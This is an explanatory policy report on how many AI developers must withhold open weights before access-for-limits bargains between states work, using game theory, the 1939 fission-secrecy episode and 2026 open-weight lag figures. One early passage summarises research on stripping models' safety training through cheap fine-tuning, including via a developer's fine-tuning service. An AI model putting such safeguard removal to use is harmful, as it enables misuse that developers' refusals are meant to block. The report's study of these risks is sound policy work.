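# How many AI developers must join before withholding open weights works: free-riding and minimum-participation conditions

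## What is open-release restraint, and what would it protect?

Open-release restraint is a developer's decision or promise not to publish the weights of AI models above a stated level of ability. A developer can do this alone, out of caution or to protect its sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold the weights of their strongest models. Restraint matters for diplomacy once governments want to trade access to advanced AI for limits on AI, because a state has little reason to accept limits in return for something it can download free.

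### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

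Most developers of frontier models (the most capable models in existence at a given date) keep the weights on servers they control. Customers use the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model on the developer's server and receive its answers. The developer can log requests, block some of them, cut off an abusive customer and quickly change the model for everyone. A model is closed if customers can use it only in this way, without getting access to the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it.

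Between closed models and open weights, some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. A few developers go beyond open weights and publish the training data and code as well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that only this last kind is strictly "open source", though journalists and companies use the term for nearly any downloadable model. The distinction hardly matters for an access bargain, because a state needs only the weights to use a model. Licences don't change much either. The paper cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence forbade.

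### Why nobody can take a release back

A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model's weights, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them, run them offline or post them elsewhere. The developer also can't ensure that everyone gets repairs. It can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user by updating its own servers, whereas each user of an open-weight model decides whether to install the new version. A developer that withholds a model can therefore still release it later, but it cannot undo a release.

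Publishing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and a user who has the weights can reverse that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens the safeguards, so a user can break them without meaning to. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, but a developer can monitor that service or shut it down.

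Several of these results come from older models, and defences have since improved somewhat. The more promising ones leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less dangerous knowledge for anyone to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also note OpenAI's report that hostile fine-tuning did not push its open-weight gpt-oss models past the company's high-capability thresholds. They consider it uncertain how well such defences would work against real attackers.

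Testing before release helps, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that people keep improving a model after its weights are public, so its abilities on release day can understate what it will later be able to do. A developer that misjudges this can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights.

### The access bargain

An access bargain is an agreement in which states accept limits on AI in return for access to advanced AI or its benefits. The idea comes from nuclear policy. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, US President Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology to prevent the spread of the bomb. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes the result as a grand bargain in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons, and would get civilian technology and expertise. The later Non-Proliferation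 Treaty rests on a similar exchange. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which follows Klein and Patrick, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, nuclear-armed states promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology, and access depends on compliance with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

Writers on AI have proposed a similar exchange. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that tying access to compliance with safety protocols could draw states into international cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes in its review of treaty proposals that this incentive is meant mainly for states that are not at the forefront of AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to provide access within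 a US-led partnership. Users in a participating state could call the frontier model directly through an API, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed body in that state, which would run its own API. The public cannot download the weights under either arrangement.

Suppose a middle-sized country with no frontier developer signs such an agreement. It lets inspectors into its large data centres and accepts a ceiling on the models its companies may train. In return, its hospitals, ministries and firms get access to a closed frontier model. A few months later, a company outside the agreement publishes the weights of a model that is just as good. A neighbouring country that never signed downloads it, and so gets an equally good model without accepting inspections or a ceiling.

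The first country now carries a burden for an advantage it no longer has. Had it known what would happen in June, it might not have signed. The agreement is also harder to enforce, because the other members can no longer punish a breach by cutting off access. A country caught hiding a data centre would lose its API account and switch to the free model the same week. Nobody can withdraw the free model, which makes it more attractive than the closed one in that respect. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the problems of benefit sharing, since a powerful state could threaten to withdraw access to extract unrelated concessions. A government worried about that might prefer the download if the two models were equally good.

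Nuclear precedent is least useful here. A country that wanted a reactor in 1960 needed fuel, parts and engineers that only a few governments could supply, whereas an AI developer can post model weights on the internet for anyone to download.

A freely downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialised machines while others fit on a personal device, and a country short of computing power gets less out of the weights than a country with more. An access bargain could therefore offer computing power or money in place of a model. Dennis and colleagues list both as shareable benefits, and a rival developer can't give either away by publishing weights.

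Restraint by open-weight developers is also not enough on its own to make access valuable. If closed developers sell API access to customers anywhere, a country outside the agreement can buy it without joining. Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, and they warn that benefit sharing may be "redundant" where markets spread the benefits anyway. An access bargain therefore works only if closed developers withhold something from non-members and nobody else publishes an equivalent.

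### Open-weight lag

In practice, the equivalent model appears later. The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months on a general index, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities.

The lag sets an upper limit on what access is worth, and a little algebra shows how. Let *v(t)* be what a state gains in a year from using a model as good as the closed frontier at date *t*, and let *L* be the lag. Outside the agreement the state has the best free model, which is as good as the frontier was *L* months ago and is worth *v(t − L)*. Access to the closed model therefore adds

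*v(t) − v(t − L)*

and, if access is all the agreement offers, the state has a reason to join only when this exceeds the yearly cost of the limits. If each month of progress at the frontier adds a constant amount *g* to the yearly gain, the difference is just *gL*. Take *g* as $1 million and the cost of the limits as $6 million a year. With a lag of twelve months, access is worth $12 million and the state signs. With a lag of four months it is worth $4 million and the state stays out. A lag of zero makes the offer worthless however good the model is.

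Each month members must wait before using a new model takes a month off the advantage the lag gives them. If the agreement requires three months of safety checks first, a four-month lag leaves them one month of advantage.

Real values of *v* won't rise in a straight line. For many uses an older model is adequate, and extra ability adds little. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that the models that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough, whether or not they were the best. For a state that thinks this way, even a long lag is worth little. A state defending its power grid against attackers who have the newest model could value four months very highly. The lag at which an access bargain starts to work will therefore differ between states.

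*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when the prize for being first is large, whether the two can avoid a technology race depends on the size of the gap between them. For an access bargain, the gap between what members receive and what anyone can get for free also matters.

An agreement on restraint would try to widen this further gap. The measure of its success is the residual lag, which is the open-weight lag that would remain if every member withheld its weights and all non-members released theirs. Restraint covers only deliberate publication. A thief could also spread a closed model's weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation,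 training one model on the outputs of another.

### The developers whose restraint would count

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Xiaomi. Developers elsewhere include Mistral in France and Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly in 2025 and warned that the leading group could change within months.

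Some companies release the weights of some models and withhold those of others. Epoch AI's table of models lists some of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind, known for closed models, have each published the weights of a smaller one. Under a promise of restraint, a company would withhold the weights of its strongest models, as it may already do with some of its others. The change can be small in practice. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released its weights on July 27. Under a promise covering K3, Moonshot could still have announced the model and sold access to it, but would not have released the weights.

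Whether developers should withhold open weights is disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges the danger of misuse, but also the danger that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. We can study what restraint would require without settling this dispute, and the answer is as useful to opponents of restraint as to supporters.

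### Free-riding and conditional promises

A company that keeps its best weights private gives up users, reputation and influence that a rival can gain by publishing. The rival can therefore free-ride, meaning it benefits from others' restraint without making the same sacrifice. The main concern is the uncommitted developer, one that could release a strong open-weight model and has not promised to refrain.

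Treaties among states face the same difficulty, and their drafters often address it with a minimum-participation condition, a rule that obligations begin only when a stated number, share or list of parties has joined. The treaty's entry into force is the moment those obligations begin. For AI developers, the rule might read: "This agreement binds its signatories from the day on which six of the following eight companies have signed." A party is pivotal if the condition cannot be met without it. If all eight companies had to sign, each would be pivotal and could keep the agreement from taking effect by not signing.

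A conditional pledge serves a similar purpose without a common treaty. It binds the developer who makes it only if other named developers make or keep the same promise. For example, Mistral might promise to withhold the weights of models above some level for as long as Alibaba and DeepSeek do. The pledge depends on what other developers do, whereas the "if-then commitments" common in AI safety policy are usually triggered by what a model turns out to be able to do.

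The question is how many developers would have to withhold their strongest models to make an access bargain worth signing for a state, which developers those are, and on what condition each could safely promise to withhold them.

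## Why can one uncommitted developer undo the restraint of all the others?

A state that wants a free model needs only one, and it will download the best it can find. The open-weight lag therefore depends on the strongest model anyone publishes. If nine developers withhold their weights but a tenth publishes a model as good as theirs, withholding doesn't lengthen the lag.

### The best free model sets the lag

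Partial participation achieves more in climate policy than in withholding open weights. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other countries do, so if nine of ten equal emitters halve their emissions and the tenth does nothing, the total still falls by 45 per cent. But if nine of ten equally able developers withhold their weights and the tenth publishes, the lag is as short as if all ten had published.

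Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Emission cuts are a public good in which contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods for which this is not so. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, as the weakest link sets the strength of a chain. In a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets it. Free models are a best-shot good, because the best one serves everybody, and restraint is a weakest-link good for the same reason. If *Lᵢ* is the number of months by which developer *i*'s best published model trails the closed frontier, the open-weight lag is

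*L* = min(*L₁*, *L₂*, …, *Lₙ*)

Suppose four developers can publish models that trail the frontier by two, three, five and nine months. If they all publish, the best open model is two months behind the frontier. If only the five-month developer withholds its model, the lag stays at two months. If only the two-month developer withholds, the lag grows to three months, and if the two-month and three-month developers both withhold, it grows to five.

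Hirshleifer concludes that people provide too little of a weakest-link good, but that the shortfall is much milder than for goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Someone who holds back on a weakest-link good can't rely on others to make up the difference, and so loses the good too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments and found strong support for it. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) reaches a related result for "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. It shows that countries can find self-enforcing arrangements for such goods that leave the members better off.

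All of this assumes that the party who breaks the chain wanted the good. A government that hoped for an access bargain loses something when a free model ruins it, but the company that published the model may lose very little, and it keeps the users it gained. Hirshleifer's optimism therefore applies better to governments than to developers.

### Ten developers at ten per cent each

Restraint can fail even among developers with nothing to gain from publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each agent has to estimate whether the step would serve the common good, and each estimate contains some error. If the step is in fact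 harmful, one agent who is too optimistic is enough to cause the harm.

In their model the true value of the step is *V\**, which is negative when the step is harmful, and each agent's estimate is *V\** plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given agent wrongly estimates a positive value is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**). The chance that all *n* agents hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided their errors are independent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

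*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does, *P*, is 65 per cent. To bring *P* down to 10 per cent, each developer's own chance would have to fall to about 1 per cent. Developers also face the same choice again with every new generation of models. Even if each has only a 1 per cent chance of releasing per generation, the chance of at least one release within five generations is about 40 per cent.

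The weak point is independence. Developers watch the same market, and several of them answer to the same government, so their decisions will tend to go together. They also differ a great deal in how keen they are to publish. Both facts matter, even if the average chance stays at 10 per cent:

| How ten developers decide (average chance of release: 10%) | Chance of at least one release |
| --- | --- |
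| All ten always make the same decision | 10% |
| A price war, with a 20% chance of happening, raises each developer's chance to 42%; otherwise it is 2% | 35% |
| Each decides independently, with a 10% chance | 65% |
| Each decides independently; one has a 90% chance and the others about 1% | 91% |

The 65 per cent figure is not a forecast, because the true chance would be lower if developers face shared pressures and higher if one developer is especially keen to release. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but a developer that expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to wait, so even a rumour could raise every developer's chance of releasing.

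Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. An agent can consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If nine informed colleagues have held back, the tenth has probably overrated the idea. In one version of their model, each of four similar agents should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error. Alternatively, everyone able to take the step can vote and accept the majority's decision.

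*The Unilateralist's Curse* also raises an objection to its own proposal of deference. Deference would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, draws on the paper's admission that history doesn't clearly favour deference. If publishing weights does more good than harm, the formula gives the chance that at least one developer does the right thing by publishing. An advocate of open models can therefore accept the mathematics and welcome the result.

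For an access bargain, the bigger limitation is that nobody in the model is selfish. A vote may sway a developer that publishes because it believes in openness, but it won't sway one that publishes to win customers, because that developer isn't mistaken about its own interests.

### Fear and temptation

A selfish developer might publish because it fears being the only one to hold back, or because it wants to be the only one to publish. These motives need different remedies, and game theory has a standard model of each. The tables below show the choices of two developers, A and B, with equally good models. Each cell gives A's gain and then B's, in arbitrary units.

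In an assurance game, each developer likes joint restraint best:

| Assurance game | B withholds | B publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A withholds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A publishes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by withholding and 3 by publishing, so A withholds. If B publishes, A gets nothing by withholding and 2 by publishing, so A publishes. It is therefore stable for both developers to withhold or for both to publish, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should withhold if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

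That confidence is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose A benefits from withholding only if nine others all withhold too, and they decide independently. Each of the nine must then be about 96 per cent likely to withhold before A should take the risk. Ten developers could therefore all want joint restraint and still all publish.

Now raise the gain from being the only one to publish from 3 to 6 and leave everything else alone. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

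| Prisoner's dilemma | B withholds | B publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A withholds** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A publishes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by publishing whatever B does, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although both would have preferred 4.

Suppose A promises to withhold its weights once B makes the same promise. In the assurance game, this is enough to keep both developers from publishing, because A is never bound while B is free, and neither gains by breaking its word once both have promised. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition still protects A from being bound alone, but once the promises take effect, each developer can raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by publishing.

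If a court could hold both developers to their promises, and neither promise took effect without the other, each would get 2 by refusing to sign and 4 by signing, so both would sign even in the prisoner's dilemma. But a Chinese company and an American one would struggle to find such a court, and no judgment could recall weights already released. With more than two developers, the pact must also require the signature of everyone who is tempted to release. If it can start without some capable developer, that developer remains free to release its weights and get 6. Requiring every signature solves this problem but makes the pact less likely to start. If each of ten parties independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the pact fails about 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that treaties needing every ratification are the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since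 a single party can block the action rather than bring it about.

The threat of retaliation can partly replace a court. Developers release new models repeatedly, so A could respond to a breach by publishing its own next model. B would then get 6 once and 2 in every later round if it broke the pact, compared with 4 in every round if it kept it. The threat is enough to deter B if B values each round at least half as much as the one before. But carrying out the threat would put a second strong model on the internet, which the states in the access bargain wanted to avoid.

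### Why developers publish

Which game developers are in depends on what they get out of publishing.

One motive for releasing open weights is adoption. A free model attracts programmers, who build tools around it and may later pay the developer for hosting or support. This gain is largest when no comparable free model exists. If seven of eight developers withhold their weights, the eighth gets all the attention they would otherwise have shared. A developer therefore gains more by breaking a pact when more of the others keep it, which pushes developers towards the prisoner's dilemma.

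Price competition can give a developer a reason to release its weights or to withhold them. A company whose model is slightly worse than the leaders' can't charge much for it, so it is tempted to give the model away and make it harder for the leaders to charge for theirs. But the same company might be publishing only because its rivals do, since few customers will pay for a model when they can download a similar one. In that case the company is in an assurance game, because it could start charging if its rivals stopped publishing, and might be glad to.

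Governments care about influence. A country whose models run in foreign ministries and universities gains some say over technical standards, and perhaps some goodwill. If a rival power withholds its models, a country that keeps publishing faces no competition for that influence, so it has a strong temptation to continue. A government that also fears misuse of strong models might still prefer joint restraint.

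A company that sells hardware is harder to persuade than either game suggests. Nvidia publishes models and also sells the processors they run on, so it may gain customers when more people run models on their own machines, whoever made the models. Such a company might prefer everyone publishing to nobody publishing. In the tables, its gain when both publish would then be above 4, and it would not sign even a conditional or enforceable agreement unless somebody paid it or its government compelled it.

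These cases are hard to distinguish from the release record, because a developer that publishes while its rivals publish may be tempted or may just not want to be the only one charging. The models that Alibaba and Meta offer only through an API are a little more informative. They suggest that both companies sometimes expect to earn more by selling a model than by publishing it, even when rivals' models are free. Such companies might need little more than reassurance.

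Developers probably have different incentives. Some would withhold their weights if they were assured that the others would too, while others would be tempted to release even then. Restraint is a weakest-link good, which means its level depends on the least restrained developer. If nine developers want only reassurance and the tenth is tempted to release, the tenth determines the lag before open weights are available.

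### The physicists who tried it in 1939

Physicists faced a similar problem in January 1939, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep any such result from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces the idea to 1935, when Szilard suggested sharing dangerous findings only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

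The two people most likely to find the neutrons were Enrico Fermi, at Columbia, and Frédéric Joliot, in Paris. Fermi's response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, which he considered remote. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it."

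Szilard already knew Joliot, who had once written to offer him the use of a high-voltage laboratory (Joliot, 1937). On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to warn Joliot that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

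The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller urged delay. Fermi disagreed but said he would go along with the majority, much as Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend, and had the papers held. When news of the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard argued that the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases, was still unpublished. If the Americans withheld their results, he said, Joliot "would have to come around", because they would see his results while he wouldn't see theirs.

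Szilard's group offered a small bargain in which laboratories that delayed publication would get early access to each other's papers. On March 31 the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington that had also seen neutrons agreed to hold back its future papers. The American offer implicitly depended on others doing the same. Eugene Wigner warned the British physicist Paul Dirac that American scientists might suffer if they withheld results and others published.

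Joliot refused, and on April 7 his team sent *Nature* an estimate that each split atom releases three to four neutrons. After the article appeared on April 22, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart credits it with setting off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The sources disagree about why Joliot refused. His cable of April 5 called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. In a letter of April 19, he told Szilard that such reports were his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle but said that, to be effective, it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter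 in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans had joined.

Joliot's letter mentions only the leaks, which were the most polite reason to give, but Weart found other motives in the team's later recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees, and feared that others would publish first and get the credit. Without that credit, they might not get money to develop nuclear power. Distrust of the pact fits the assurance game, but the hope of credit and money is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

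False reports did much to undo the physicists' restraint. Szilard explained by cable that the neutrons in the American news story were a harmless side effect, not the ones that mattered. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had to decide whether to release the papers. According to Szilard, Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy, but Pegram did not know this and chose to publish.

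Both sides also overestimated the competition. The French and Fermi believed that physicists everywhere were looking for the same neutrons, but Weart finds only one group besides the French running a similar experiment at the time. Bostrom and colleagues add Joseph Rotblat, who made the observation in 1939 and at first told nobody. If each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of releasing its results, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three laboratories and 65 per cent with ten. Anyone who believed there were ten would have thought restraint much less likely to hold than it was.

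### Secrecy in 1940, and how far the parallel goes

A year later the physicists succeeded. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In neutral America, Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design and persuaded a few colleagues to hold back theirs, including Louis Turner, whose paper pointed the way to plutonium. Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of.

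Then in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards plutonium. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him any paper on fission, so that his committee could decide whether it was safe to print. Scientists whose papers were withheld would eventually see them published with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

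Breit needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every physicist. He also made it easier for authors to withhold papers by protecting their claims to be first. Szilard had gone further and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. By June the Germans were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

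In one respect, withholding model weights is easier than keeping nuclear physics secret. Anyone can measure a physical fact, but a rival who knows that a model exists still has to spend a fortune training one as good. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) notes that the prospect of an enormously destructive bomb was already common knowledge in 1939. After the war, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, former bomb scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept".

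In other respects, AI developers face a harder task than the physicists did. A developer can publish weights online without an editor's approval. Szilard could leave German laboratories out of his pact because he wanted to keep results from them, and once the war began, those laboratories had military reasons to keep quiet too. A pact on open weights can't leave out a capable rival, who may have strong reasons to publish. It also can't offer a company that wants users an equivalent of Breit's promise of a date and an acknowledgement, because the company's model may be out of date by the time it is free to publish.

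## How many developers would have to join, and which ones?

A pact to withhold open weights needs every developer that could publish a good enough model soon enough. The number depends mainly on how long a lead the access bargain must offer. At the end of July 2026, a bargain that required a three-month lead depended on one open-weight developer, Moonshot, while one that required six months depended on at least six companies.

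### The counting rule

Suppose access to a new closed model is worth 10 units a month to a state until an equally good model is free, and the concessions it makes in return cost 60 units. The state then needs a residual lag of more than six months. For a monthly value *b* and a cost *C*, the lag must exceed

*L\** = *C* / *b*

To find out who has to join, rank the developers by how far their best open-weight model trails the closed frontier and cross out the members of the pact. The best developer left sets the residual lag. Take six developers, A to F, whose models trail by 2, 4, 5, 7, 7 and 12 months:

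| Members | Residual lag | Value of access | Worth a cost of 60? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 months | 20 | No |
| A | 4 months | 40 | No |
| A, B | 5 months | 50 | No |
| A, B, C | 7 months | 70 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | 7 months | 70 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | 12 months | 120 | Yes |
| B, C, D, E, F | 2 months | 20 | No |

Three members are enough if they are A, B and C, but five members without A achieve nothing. The smallest group that works is always the set of developers whose lag is *L\** or less. If any of them stays out, its model appears too early, while all other developers are too far behind to undermine the agreement.

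A small change in the cost can greatly change the number of members needed. If the concessions cost 75 units instead of 60, the lag must exceed seven and a half months, and the pact needs five members instead of three. D and E must both join, because they have equally good models: D joining alone would not lengthen the lag, but both joining would add five months.

The ranking has to cover what developers could publish as well as what they have published. The pact therefore also depends on any company that sells a strong model through an API, even if it has never published a model's weights.

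Nor can a pact withdraw the models that are already public. If the best of them trails the frontier by *A* months on the day the pact takes effect, then *s* months later the residual lag is

*R(s)* = min(*A* + *s*, lag of the best non-member)

Even if every developer joins, the lag grows by only one month per month. A pact that starts with a four-month lag and needs a lag of more than six months must therefore hold for over two months before states have a reason to stay in it.

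### From scores to months

The rule needs lags in months, but tests of AI models produce scores. Dborin explains the usual conversion in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which is to measure how much earlier the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's score.

The scores often come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines its tests of AI models into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, which it introduced in late October 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests are mostly in English and text-based, so a state that wants a model for its own language may face a different lag.

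*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the look-back method to this index. It tracks 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 beat every open model before them. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It was shortest, at 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, the lag was 3.4 months, measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

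These figures are in line with Epoch AI's four-month average, which dates from May. That average and AISI's cyber estimate, which Hedlin dates to July, both predate Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Points on the index don't convert into months at a fixed rate, because closed developers' models improve in jumps. On the scale in use in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 11 points behind the best closed model when it came out, and GLM-5.2 was nine points behind. Yet DeepSeek's model trailed by less time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 just before GLM-5.2 appeared, which immediately widened the gap in points.

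The look-back method also counts from the day a closed model first appears, whether or not anyone can use it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed the field on June 16, Fable 5 led with 60 points but was unavailable. The best model customers could buy was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. A state that had accepted limits in return for Opus 4.8 would then have been better off with the free model, at least on this index. For an access bargain, the lag should therefore be measured from the model that members receive.

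### A pact that began in June 2026

Suppose a pact had taken effect in mid-June 2026, just before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The best open-weight models then were DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, both from Chinese developers, and each scored 44 points. Counting back from DeepSeek's model, the lag was about 3.9 months.

The ranking had changed a lot six weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 entered with a score of 57 in mid-July, and Moonshot published its weights on July 27. Fable 5 had been the first closed model to score that high, on June 9, so Moonshot was 1.7 months behind at the end of July. The table below applies the same calculation to other developers and gives ranges where the scores don't allow an exact figure.

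| Developer | Best model by July 31, 2026 | Score | Months behind the closed frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57 | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 (weights withheld) | 54 | 3 to 4.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 4.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (weights withheld) | 51 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | 4.9 to 5.4 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 44 | 5.4 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 5.4 or more |

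This calculation adds members to the pact one at a time and assumes that SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Meta keep withholding their weights. With no members, the residual lag at the end of July is 1.7 months. If Moonshot joins, GLM-5.2 becomes the best free model and the lag rises to 4.9 months. If Z.ai joins too, DeepSeek's V4 Flash becomes the best free model, which adds half a month at most. If DeepSeek also joins, the lag is no more than 5.4 months, because V4 Pro and M3 were public before the pact began. MiniMax and Xiaomi could then join without changing the lag yet.

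Moonshot's signature alone adds more than three months to the lag, and all the others together add about another half a month once it has signed. If everyone except Moonshot signs, the lag stays at 1.7 months.

A pact requiring a three-month lag therefore needed only Moonshot to change what it was doing. A pact requiring six months would have needed Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with SpaceXAI and Meta, which would have had to keep withholding. Xiaomi was a borderline case. Even then, the states would have had to wait until late August for the older models to fall six months behind.

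The table leaves out some companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, an American start-up that released an open-weight model called Inkling in July. None of them could have been ahead of Z.ai in mid-July, because Artificial Analysis listed every developer with a model scoring above 50 on July 17 and the list did not include them. They could have scored anywhere up to 50, so six is a minimum.

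Crossing out members also assumes that everybody else's models would have been the same. If Moonshot and DeepSeek had published nothing, smaller developers would have had fewer good models to study and build on, and might have progressed more slowly. But a non-member might have put more money into its next release, knowing it would be the best free model in the world. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

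### What one release did in November

On October 24, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, sold access to it, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Artificial Analysis launched v5 of its index between those dates. The delay was close to an experiment, because for about a week readers could use the ranking to distinguish what Moonshot had built from what anyone could download.

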